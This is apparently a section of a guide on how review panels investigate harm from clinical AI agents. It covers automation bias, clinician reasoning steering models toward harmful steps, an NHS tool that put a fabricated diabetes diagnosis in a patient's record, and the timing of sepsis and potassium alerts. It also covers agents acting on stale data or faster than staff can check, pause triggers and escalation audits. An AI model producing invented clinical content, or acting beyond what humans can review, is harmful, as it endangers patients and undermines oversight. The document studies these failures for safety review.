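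Low overall rates of harm can also mislead a panel. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists using an AI model that reads lung tissue images harmfully adopted a wrong suggestion in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 readings, so they adopted its error in 10% of the readings where it made one. The second figure is more relevant to a panel reviewing an event, because the panel already knows that the AI was wrong.

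The same trial gives a reason not to withdraw a tool after one bad case. When pathologists used the model, they corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and lost accuracy in 32 readings. The panel can treat automation bias as a likely contributor to an event and still conclude that patients are better off with the tool.

### When clinicians mislead the agent

Clinicians can also influence the agent. A doctor may leave out a symptom, copy an outdated line into a note, or ask a question that assumes a diagnosis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of language models. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

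When the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o, an older model, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. When an expert's reasoning included the correct diagnosis, the models did 20.4 points better on average, partly because they could copy it.

The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps, and the models often repeated them. On average, they repeated 32.1% of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death. When Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, that figure fell to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped in the three models they tested. These were simulated conversations about diagnosis, and none of the models carried out its recommendations.

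When an agent copies a clinician's guess, the next clinician can easily mistake the copy for a second opinion. Suppose a doctor writes "probably a viral infection" in a referral, and the agent then lists viral infection first in its summary for the next doctor. The second doctor sees two sources that agree, although both come from the same guess.

Reviewers can test whether the clinician's opinion steered the agent by replaying the case with the opinion removed and the facts left in. If the agent lists a different diagnosis in most of the new runs, the opinion probably steered it. Reviewers should also replay the case with any missing facts restored.

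Earlier corrections deserve the same scrutiny if the agent keeps a memory. In another invented case, an agent flags a woman's poor kidney result. Her doctor correctly explains that she was dehydrated that week and tells the agent to stop flagging her kidney results. A year later her kidneys fail, and the agent renews her metformin without a warning. The doctor's explanation applied only to that week, but the clinic left his instruction in place. Reviewers will find this only if they examine the agent's stored memory as well as the inputs from the day of the event.

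### What usage records can show

Software may record when a clinician opened the agent's output, how long it stayed on screen, what she changed, and whether she approved or overrode it. These records can contradict people's memories, for instance by showing that a nurse approved a renewal before she opened the summary. They are much weaker evidence of how carefully she thought about the decision.

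Time on screen is useful mainly at the extremes. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word summary takes 75 seconds to read, so a nurse who approved it after five seconds did not read it all. Quick approval may still be competent, because a doctor who examined the patient an hour earlier may need only to confirm the drug and dose. Ten minutes on screen might mean that the doctor was checking carefully or answering the telephone.

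Reviewers should look at what the clinician did before she approved the renewal. A quick approval is reassuring if she had already opened the laboratory results, but if she had opened nothing else, reviewers should ask what she already knew about the patient. They can also compare her approval time with her usual time and with her colleagues' times on similar cases. If everyone approves renewals in five seconds, there is probably a problem with the workload or the screen.

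Edits are also hard to interpret. Researchers often measure edit distance, which is how much of a draft a clinician changed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots edited nearly all the drafts they used. For each faulty draft in the message simulation, however, several physicians made edits but left the error in place. A long edit might only remove padding. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts give physicians more editing to do.

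A clinician may also change the draft's wording but keep its approach. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes an earlier study of GPT-4 in which the replies that physicians edited were more similar to the AI drafts than to the replies physicians wrote themselves. Reviewers should compare the draft with the final version and check whether the clinician changed anything that mattered to the patient's safety.

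Omissions are especially easy to miss because there is nothing on the screen to correct. Biro and Ratwani describe another simulation in which AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, produced 44 drafts with 127 errors. Omissions were the most common type. Reviewers can't tell from a record of edits whether the clinician noticed an omission and decided it was unimportant, or never noticed it.

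Override rates are similarly ambiguous. If clinicians override an agent in only 1% of cases, the agent may be very good or the clinicians may have stopped checking its output. Someone has to read a sample of the accepted cases to find out which is true.

### Judging whether an override was right

An override is a clinician's decision not to accept the agent's recommendation or action. To judge an override, reviewers need to return to the patient's chart and ask which decision the evidence supported at the time. Otherwise, they may assume that the clinician was right because a human made the final decision, or that the agent was right because the patient came to harm after the override.

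*Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a decision support tool at Stanford Health Care. The tool reads patients' notes before surgery and flags patients who may need a hospital physician to share their care with the surgeons. It follows fixed steps, and physicians make the final decision. Over about five months, the tool assessed 6,193 cases, and physicians recorded whether they agreed with its assessment in 1,077 of them.

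In 19 of those cases, the physician wanted shared care for a patient the tool had not flagged. Wang and colleagues reviewed every chart and found that the tool had misapplied clear criteria in only two.

| Main reason for the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The tool's criteria did not cover the patient's situation | 7 |
| The physician made a mistake, such as overlooking that an outside group was treating the patient | 3 |
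| Someone made an error on the feedback form | 3 |
| Complications arose after the tool's assessment | 2 |
| The notes before surgery were incomplete | 2 |
| The tool misapplied clear criteria | 2 |

Wang and colleagues also reviewed 30 cases in which the tool had flagged a patient and the physician judged the case too simple for shared care. Physicians later shared the patient's care in 15 of these cases. The original physician had overlooked qualifying criteria in six of them, and the patient's condition had become more complex in five. Of the 15 patients whose care was not later shared, six clearly met the criteria and nine were borderline. At least 12 of the 30 overrides were therefore probably mistaken under the hospital's own rules.

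Members of the team that built the tool took part in the judgements, so these findings would be stronger if outside reviewers had made them. Physicians had also given feedback on only 17% of cases. But any hospital can copy the method, and it shows why reviewers shouldn't count every override as an error by the tool, since three of the 19 apparent misses were form-filling mistakes.

Wang and colleagues' chart review did not include cases in which the physician and the tool agreed, so it can't show how often both were wrong. During the tool's development, physicians' routine decisions had identified only 55% of eligible patients. To find cases in which physicians should have overridden the tool but didn't, a hospital also has to sample cases in which they agreed with it.

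When reviewing a clinician's failure to override the agent, the panel should ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen, time and knowledge of the patient would have found a reason to look further. It can put the question to several nurses who don't know the outcome. In the metformin case, most of them might look further if the summary said "kidney function: not available" but approve a summary that left out kidney function. If so, the clinic should change the summary before it retrains the nurse.

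### A false diabetes diagnosis in England

In 2025 a man in his twenties who had never had diabetes was invited to a diabetic eye screening in London. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the apparent source to a summary in his medical record labelled as generated by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. The summary appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

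The summary did not mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed them to probable heart disease, and listed type 2 diabetes along with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis when the man came for a routine blood test, and the two of them found the summary in his record.

An NHS representative, Dr Matthew Noble, called the event a "one-off case of human error". He said the medical summariser, a member of staff who was checking the document, had noticed and corrected the mistakes but then got distracted and saved the original version instead. He added that the tool only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before it is filed.

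This account may be true, and it would explain how the false summary entered the record, but not why the tool produced a summary that bore no relation to the man's illness. Saving the original version would have done no harm if it had been accurate. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

A review could test the explanation with evidence missing from Noble's statement. The software may have kept the corrected version, or at least a record of when the summariser opened, edited and saved the document. Reviewers could also examine why it was so easy to save the uncorrected version. They should ask whether the summariser was a clinician, because Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of tools in Annie's regulatory class before it enters a patient's record.

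Nothing in the published account supports calling the event a "one-off". The invented address looks like placeholder text, so the tool may have processed a sample document or filled gaps with made-up details. Either way, other patients could have received similar text. To show that the event was isolated, someone would have to search other records for the same address and diagnoses and review a sample of the tool's summaries. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions about the case.

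The best-supported finding is that a faulty summary and a failed check both contributed. The man escaped serious harm because he knew his own history and a nurse took his doubts seriously. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, found in 2026 that patients are often the ones who notice AI scribes' mistakes. Reviewers should interview the patient about the record, but they shouldn't rely on patients who are very ill or have trouble reading to catch the next mistake.

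### Who answers for a missed error

Some safety researchers warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who absorb the blame for an AI system's errors because they gave the final approval. A hospital may introduce an agent to save time and then assign a nurse to check hundreds of its outputs. People are poor at this kind of monitoring, so she will miss some errors. If the hospital blames her for each one, the people who designed, bought and configured the agent have little reason to improve it.

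Contracts can make this worse. Ratwani said at an event covered by Healthcare Innovation that electronic health record vendors typically have clauses protecting them from liability, and that he sees AI heading the same way. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing legal claims, has warned that UK doctors could face claims over AI errors. It wants the law to treat AI tools as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which could make it easier to hold developers responsible, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

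Clinicians still have a professional duty to check what they approve. El Arab and colleagues cite the International Council of Nurses, which holds nurses personally accountable for ethical practice and expects them to use judgement when they accept or delegate responsibility. Checking can also prevent a lot of harm. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checks would probably become less careful if nobody had to answer for their quality.

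This reply is convincing when the clinician had a realistic chance to find the error. If the nurse saw that the kidney result was missing and had time to look it up, she should explain why she approved the renewal. If the screen didn't show that the result was missing, or if she had only one minute for a check that takes two, the people who set up the process have more to explain than she does. Leaders who have seen the message simulation can't reasonably treat a physician's signature as proof that someone caught every error.

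The panel should describe what the clinician could have checked and who decided how the check would work. It can record these facts without settling legal liability. El Arab and colleagues found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error, so there is no tested model for dividing responsibility further.

### Handovers between agent, nurse and physician

In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) count handovers among the riskiest moments in health care. They argue that researchers need to study handovers between AI and clinicians separately, because a format that works between two people may not work between an agent and a person. The recipient can miss a danger if the handover contains too little information, or so much that the danger is hard to find.

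In an invented example, a man tells a renewal agent that his ankles have swollen. The agent sends a note to the nurse and a copy to his physician, then marks the task complete. Both read the note, but neither calls the patient. The nurse sees the physician's name on it and assumes he will call, while the physician sees that the nurse received it first and waits to hear from her.

To find such a gap, reviewers should interview the nurse and physician separately and ask each who they expected to act next, and why. They can compare the answers with the written procedure and the agent's log. A log entry that marks the task complete may show only that the message arrived. Reviewers need to know whether a named person accepted the task, because until then the clinic had no reason to think anyone had taken responsibility for the patient's problem.

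Shift changes can also cause confusion. An agent may still be working on a case after the nurse who received its first message has gone home. If it sends later messages to the same inbox, her replacement may see a question about an ankle without the conversation that led to it. Reviewers should establish who was on duty at each step and whether the agent's messages went to a particular person or to whoever was filling a role.

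People can also assume that someone else has done a check or will do it. In the metformin case, the doctor who ordered the blood test may have expected the renewal process to stop the drug if the result was poor. The nurse may have assumed that the agent had checked the woman's kidney function because the summary listed no problems.

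## Whether actions came in time

Bad timing can harm a patient even when the agent reaches the right conclusion and staff act on it correctly. The most familiar problem is acting too late, but acting too early can also cause harm. Blood cells that burst in a sample tube release potassium, so the laboratory may report a high level for a patient whose potassium is normal. Treating the patient before repeating the test could push the level dangerously low. An agent may also act on a result that a newer one has replaced, or take correct steps in the wrong order. If it arranges antibiotics before blood cultures, the cultures may fail to show which bacteria caused the infection.

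### Where the time went

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an agent to watch for dangerous laboratory results overnight. At 02:10 the laboratory system posts a potassium level high enough to stop a patient's heart. The agent reads the result at 02:30 and sends the ward a warning at 02:34. A nurse opens it at 03:20, and treatment starts at 03:50.

| Interval | Times | Minutes | What to examine |
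|---|---|---|---|
| Result available to result read | 02:10–02:30 | 20 | How often the agent checks for new results |
| Result read to agent's output | 02:30–02:34 | 4 | The model and its software |
| Output to human attention | 02:34–03:20 | 46 | Where the warning went, and what the nurse was doing |
| Attention to treatment | 03:20–03:50 | 30 | Who could order treatment, and where the drugs were |

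The agent's processing took four of the 100 minutes. Reviewers who examined only the algorithm would find that it produced a correct warning quickly, and they would miss the other 96 minutes. Thongprayoon and colleagues want evaluations of clinical agents to include time to action, but the hospital couldn't tell what to fix from the 100-minute total alone.

The first 20 minutes probably come from how often the agent is set to check for results. If it checks every half hour, a new result waits 15 minutes on average and up to 30. Prediction models in hospitals also run on a schedule. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied a widely used model from the records company Epic that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model calculated a new score every 20 minutes.

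The wait for human attention is the longest interval in the potassium case, and it can be much longer in practice. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports on TREWS, a sepsis alert system, at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of its 31,591 alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours, and never entered one for 11%. They may have seen an alert well before entering an evaluation, so these figures probably overstate the wait.

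False alarms help explain slow responses. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of the Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, clinicians would have had to assess almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. Reviewers of the potassium case should therefore count how many warnings the nurse received that night and how many mattered.

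Treatment takes time even after an alarm correctly identifies an emergency and staff recognise it. In a neonatal intensive care unit described in *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations* (2026), the median time from the team's discussion of possible sepsis to the first antibiotic was 61 minutes. The infants who turned out to have sepsis waited longer than the others (80 minutes compared with 60), though this difference is uncertain because only about 21 infants had sepsis. Higher risk scores beforehand were not associated with faster treatment.

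Reviewers can separate these intervals only if the hospital recorded when someone saw the warning. A 2026 Korean study, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found that once hospitals introduced the system, patients received stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner after a first alert, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't measure when staff acknowledged the alerts, so they can't tell whether staff noticed the patients' problems sooner or treated them faster after noticing.

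### Clocks and late entries

The times in the table may come from different clocks. Suppose the laboratory's clock runs six minutes ahead of the agent's server. A result stamped 02:10 was then available at 02:04 by the server's clock, and the agent read it 26 minutes later. The four minutes of processing would not change, because the server recorded both the start and end times.

To correct for differences between two systems' clocks, reviewers can compare the time stamps of an event that both systems recorded, such as the agent's request for the result. They should also check that every system uses the same time zone and handles the change to summer time the same way. If a record shows that treatment started before anyone ordered it, either the clocks differ or someone made an entry late.

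Late entries are normal in emergencies because nurses treat the patient before charting. If the nurse gave the first drug at 03:35 and charted it at 03:50, the last interval was 15 minutes and the whole delay was 85 minutes. Many record systems store both the time a nurse reports for a dose and the time she saved the entry, so reviewers should ask for both. The drug cabinet, infusion pump and heart monitor may have their own records.

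Late entries also affect what the agent could have known. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) notes that vital signs and laboratory data in hospital records are often delayed or inconsistently documented. If a nurse measures a falling blood pressure at 01:00 and enters it at 02:20, the agent can't respond to it before 02:20. Reviewers should time the agent's response from the entry and the patient's care from the measurement. Otherwise, they may blame the agent for the 80 minutes before the reading was entered, or overlook that delay in the patient's care.

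### Three standards for "in time"

Reviewers can compare when treatment was given with a clinical deadline, with when it would usually be given without the agent, or with the last moment at which it could have changed the outcome. Treatment can be on time by one of these standards and late by another, so reviewers should state which one they are using.

Suppose the hospital's policy is to treat a dangerous potassium level within 60 minutes of the result. The deadline would have been 03:10, so treatment came 40 minutes late. The nurse had not opened the warning when the deadline passed.

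The starting point of a deadline matters as much as its length. Sepsis guidelines recommend treatment within an hour of recognition, according to *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026). If the potassium policy also counted from recognition, the clock would start when the nurse opened the warning at 03:20, and treatment at 03:50 would meet the deadline comfortably. Counting from recognition leaves out any delay in recognizing the problem, which is the delay an agent is supposed to prevent.

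Comparing response times with usual practice shows whether the agent made care faster or slower. Suppose a laboratory technician used to phone the ward about every dangerous result, and treatment usually started within 45 minutes. If the hospital stopped these calls when it introduced the agent, and treatment then started later, care became slower even though the agent worked as designed. Reviewers should also compare the agent with simpler tools. In *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) found that a sepsis model took longer to turn positive than two standard scores that clinicians already used, although it was more accurate than either.

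The latest time at which treatment would still have helped is the hardest to establish. Suppose the patient's heart rhythm became dangerous at 03:40, and specialists judge that treatment by 03:30 would probably have prevented this. Treatment started at 03:50, so the hospital needed to save 20 minutes. A model that returned its result instantly would have saved only four. Reading the result as soon as it was posted would have saved exactly 20. A telephone call answered within five minutes would have saved 41, and treatment would have started at 03:09, just inside the policy's deadline.

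In many illnesses the risk rises gradually, so there is no single last moment when treatment could have helped. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Reviewers of a sepsis case can usually say only that earlier treatment would have improved the patient's chances. They should also estimate the last useful moment as a range, because knowing when the patient collapsed makes it tempting to choose a time just before.

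Even an official time of onset may be a poor standard. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a common definition of the illness. An alert three hours before the patient met that definition would look early to its developers, but it would come four hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. The clinicians may have been quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey about sepsis than on a busy ward, but hospitals should still be wary of counting an alert as timely just because it came before the official onset.

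### Did the alert come before the doctors acted?

Kamran and colleagues asked whether the first version of the Epic sepsis model warned clinicians of anything they did not already suspect. They examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which helps to show how ill a patient is.

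The researchers then measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, using progressively earlier cut-off points. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictions counted | Ranking score | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any time during the stay | 0.87 | 79% |
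| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 20% |

The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The performance of a comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders fell less, from 0.60 to 0.51. Since it still fell, part of the problem was probably that hospitals have less information about patients early in their stay.

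An order is only a rough sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, and the study covered one hospital. But reviewers can apply the same test to a single case. If a doctor ordered blood cultures at 01:50 and the alert arrived at 02:34, a faster response to the alert would not have helped the doctor suspect sepsis sooner.

Dutta and colleagues repeated the test on the second version of the model, which each health system trains on its own patients. They ran it silently during 198,494 hospital visits in 2024, so its scores couldn't influence care. Its ranking score for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and the score did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But this restriction could hardly have changed the result, because they had defined the onset of Sepsis-3 as the first culture or antibiotic and already counted only scores from before onset.

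Lactate orders provide a more informative test, because lactate was the first relevant order in nearly half of the Michigan cases. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the ranking score fell to 0.75. They concluded that the model did not lose significant performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but this drop suggests it lost some. A score of 0.75 is well above chance, so the newer model probably identifies some patients before their doctors suspect sepsis. Half of its correct warnings came at least 3.4 hours before onset, and a quarter came less than an hour before.

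Evaluators can also make a model look timelier than it is by counting only its highest prediction before onset. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. It scored 0.86 when they used each patient's highest prediction and 0.62 when they used all predictions. A panel should therefore look at the predictions staff saw when they could still have acted. One high prediction two days earlier, followed by many low ones, would have given the nurse little reason to worry.

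### Prompt responses and lower mortality

Claims that quick responses to alerts save lives often cite a 2022 study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), and the study focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

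Confounding weakens this comparison, because something else may have affected both the speed of the response and the patient's chances. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and a 5% risk of death, and another 100 have a confusing illness and a 15% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 80 of the obvious cases and 20 of the confusing ones. Even if promptness makes no difference, 7% of the prompt group will die, compared with 13% of the slow group.

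Adjustment removes this effect only to the extent that the records capture what made a case confusing. Staffing could also distort the comparison, because a well-staffed ward may respond faster to alerts and give better care in other ways. The bias can also run in the opposite direction if clinicians hurry to the patients who look closest to death. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study can't show whether having the system was better than not having it.

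A panel faces the same problem when it compares one late response with the hospital's prompt ones. Even if patients who get a prompt response usually survive, this patient might have died despite getting one.

### What randomised trials have found

Trials that assign alerts at random avoid most of this confounding, and their results are mixed. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a 2025 trial by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues that covered about 60,000 admissions in 74 hospital units. The trial tested their system, CONCERN, which looks for signs of deterioration in nurses' documentation. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

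This result complicates the lesson from Michigan. CONCERN also relies on clinicians' behaviour, but it may help by passing a nurse's worry to the rest of the team sooner. Its warning may be new to the doctor even if the nurse already knew about the problem. Reviewers checking whether an alert came before clinicians had recognised the problem should therefore specify which clinicians they mean.

A trial by Scott and colleagues found no such benefit. They switched on a visible alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, at different sites in random order. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), 39.0% of patients received early treatment in one condition and 38.9% in the other, and the alert had no material effect on time to antibiotics.

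Earlier trials suggest alerts help more when the response they trigger was previously slow. The 2026 review of internal medicine describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the message. In a Thai hospital where patients already received antibiotics after a median of 50 minutes, a machine learning alert saved only four minutes.

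All of these systems only warned people. An agent that ordered treatment itself could remove the 46-minute wait for attention in the potassium case, but then nobody would ask whether the sample was faulty.

### Acting on old data

An agent that works over several steps may act on a patient's record long after reading it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, warns that an agent's information is only as current as its last synchronisation with the record.

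Suppose that after the potassium treatment, the laboratory posts a normal result at 05:10. The agent last copied the record at 05:00 and prepares a second round of treatment at 05:20. Its reasoning is correct for the old result, so a trace that contains only that result will look faultless. Insulin is a common treatment for high potassium, and a second dose could make the patient's blood sugar dangerously low.

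To find out whether an agent acted on an outdated result, reviewers need to know when the laboratory took the sample, when the agent read the result and when the action took effect. They should then search the full record for newer information that arrived before the action. If they find any, they should ask why the agent didn't check again just before acting. Copying the record more often would shorten the gap, but a final check would protect the patient better.

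How old data can safely be depends on the decision. A week-old kidney result may be good enough for a routine renewal in a stable patient, while a potassium result can be out of date within an hour of treatment. Waiting for human approval can add to the delay. If a doctor approves an order three hours after the agent prepared it, she may be treating a condition the patient no longer has, so the screen should show her how old the data are.

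### Actions too fast to check

Agents can also act so quickly that nobody has time to stop them. Suppose an agent renews a prescription every ten seconds and a nurse needs two minutes to check each one. After eight hours, the agent has renewed 2,880 prescriptions and the nurse has checked 240, a gap she can't close by working harder.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes agents that already send insurance approval requests without a clinician reviewing each one, so an error may reach the insurer before anyone at the hospital sees it. The guide accepts checks after the fact only if the actions are easy to undo and too numerous to approve individually, and the hospital can reliably spot unusual ones before they cause harm. It calls for a person to approve every medication change and clinical order. Doctronic's planned final stage, in which the agent renews prescriptions alone, would not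 meet that standard. The guide offers design advice but no incident data, so hospitals can't yet tell how much harm its rules would prevent.

Whether staff can undo an action depends on how soon they notice it. If a patient can collect her tablets an hour after the agent renews them, the clinic has one hour to find a mistake and cancel the prescription. A nurse who reads the agent's log at the end of the day will usually be too late, even though the software has a "cancel" button. Reviewers should therefore compare the total time needed to detect and undo an error with the time before the action affects the patient.

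A clerk can correct a medication list in seconds, but another agent or a doctor may already have used the wrong version. Reviewers need to trace who read that version before it was corrected.

One remedy is a deliberate pause before the agent acts. The panel should ask whether there was one, how long it lasted, and whether the action went ahead or stopped if nobody responded. But a ten-minute hold on every output would have delayed the potassium warning by ten minutes. It makes more sense to send warnings at once and hold the orders that could cause harm. In an emergency, the agent could prepare the order while it calls a clinician, so that there is no delay if she agrees.

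Hospitals also need a way to stop an agent altogether. The guide recommends that they decide in advance what triggers an automatic pause, who may pause and restart the agent, and how staff will do its work in the meantime. It also recommends testing these arrangements regularly. For an agent that sorts messages, the trigger could be a sudden rise in the share it sends to an unusual destination. After an event, reviewers should establish when a trigger should have fired, when the agent actually stopped, and how many actions it completed in between. They should also count any queued orders sent after the stop, because a stop button may prevent new decisions without cancelling orders already in the queue.

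Pausing an agent can itself delay care. If the hospital switches off the potassium agent at midnight and nobody tells the laboratory to resume phoning the ward, staff may not see the next dangerous result until the morning round.

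## Whether the agent called for a human when it should have

The potassium agent sent its warning, although nobody opened it for 46 minutes. Another agent might alert nobody, or alert staff so often that they stop checking its warnings. Reviewers judging an agent's escalations (its handovers of a case or decision to a human) have to examine the ones it made and also search for those it should have made but didn't.

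### Five ways an escalation can fail

| Failure | Invented example | What reviewers should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A man tells a follow-up agent about chest pain, and it books a routine appointment | What information called for a human, and when did the agent first have it? |
| Unneeded | The agent pages a nurse because a patient mentions last year's chest X-ray | What set off the call, and how many similar calls did staff receive? |
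| Sent to the wrong person | A question about a dose goes to the billing desk | Who could have acted at that hour, and how did the agent choose the recipient? |
| Sent without the needed information | The message reads "patient has a question" and leaves out the chest pain | Could the recipient have judged the urgency from the message alone? |
| Sent and not answered | The message reaches a nurse who has gone home | Did anyone accept the case, and what did the agent do when nobody did? |

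If reviewers only count escalations, they will record the last three failures as successes, because the agent did call for a human. These failures can also overlap. If a message leaves out the chest pain and a nurse opens it an hour later, the omission may explain much of the delay.

Missed escalations include cases where the agent lacked information it needed. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) list failure to report ambiguity among the workflow problems that often underlie agents' failures, and they want evaluations to cover escalation. In the metformin case, reviewers should record a missed escalation and attribute it to the people who did not write a rule for a missing kidney result.

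### How likely a problem has to be

An agent can rarely be sure that a patient needs a human, so its designers have to decide how likely that need must be before the agent calls. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has a serious need. Let C_miss measure how bad it is not to call for a patient who has that need, and let C_false measure how bad it is to call for one who doesn't.

If the agent makes no call, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. If it calls, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Calling is therefore the better choice when

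*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 50 times worse than a needless call, the agent should call a human once the chance that one is needed reaches 1/51, or about 2%. Among patients at exactly that risk, about 50 of every 51 calls will turn out to be needless, but all 51 will have been right to make. If a miss is only ten times worse, the threshold rises to about 9%. The ratio is a value judgement, and a clinic should expect it to differ between chest pain and acne.

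The formula leaves out the effect that calls have on one another, which matters because staff have limited attention. Suppose a clinic lowers the threshold, and an agent's calls rise from 20 to 100 a night, while the needed calls among them rise from six to eight. The nurse acts promptly on 90% of calls when there are 20 a night, but only 60% when there are 100. She therefore acts promptly on 4.8 needed calls a night instead of 5.4, even though the agent makes more of them. Thongprayoon and colleagues note that threshold-based alerts often fail to capture the clinical context, which contributes to alert fatigue.

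The formula also assumes that somebody answers. If staff respond in time to only a share *r* of calls, each call prevents less harm on average, and the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + *r* × C_miss). If *r* is one half and the ratio is still 50 to 1, the threshold rises from 2% to about 4%. The clinic would usually do better to improve the response rate than to accept the higher threshold.

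Finally, the agent needs a reliable estimate of *p*. A language model will give a confidence score when asked, but the score can change with the wording of the request. Reviewers can check the scores against past cases. If the agent assigned a 2% risk to 1,000 patients and 80 of them (8%) had a serious need, its real threshold was far higher than the one its designers chose.

### An audit of 10,000 conversations

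Reviewers can find needless escalations by reading the escalated cases, but missed escalations are scattered among all the other cases. In a hypothetical audit, an agent handles 10,000 conversations and escalates 200. Clinicians read all 200 and judge that 60 met the clinic's written criteria for escalation. They then read a random sample of 490 from the other 9,800 and find two that the agent should have escalated.

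Reviewers read one in 20 of the conversations the agent did not escalate and found two that needed a human, which suggests about 40 misses in total. The agent correctly escalated about 60 others, so it caught about 60 of the 100 cases that needed a human, a sensitivity of about 60%.

That estimate is based on only two cases, so it is very uncertain. The 95% range is about 5 to 144 for the number of misses and roughly 29% to 92% for sensitivity. The clinic can't yet tell whether its agent catches nearly every case or misses most of them. Even if the reviewers had found no misses in the sample, the agent could have missed about 60 cases, which would put its sensitivity at 50%.

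Overall accuracy would hide the problem. The agent made about 180 wrong decisions (140 needless calls and 40 misses), so it was right 98.2% of the time. An agent that never called anyone would have been right 99% of the time, because only about 100 patients needed a human. If one miss counts as much as 50 needless calls, the 40 misses count as much as 2,000, so they are a bigger problem than the 140 needless calls.

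A larger sample would narrow the range. If the reviewers read 1,960 of the unescalated conversations and found eight misses, the estimate would still be 60%, but the range would be about 43% to 78%. At five minutes each, this would take 163 hours instead of 41. A faster approach is to read a large share of the conversations that mention symptoms such as chest pain or fainting and a small random share of the rest, then divide the number of misses found in each group by the share of that group read. The random sample is necessary because a search for known danger words can't find patients who described the danger in other words.

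### A structured test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known test of AI triage advice. The test took place within days of OpenAI launching ChatGPT Health for consumers on 7 January 2026. ChatGPT Health is a chatbot, so it can escalate only by advising the user to seek care.

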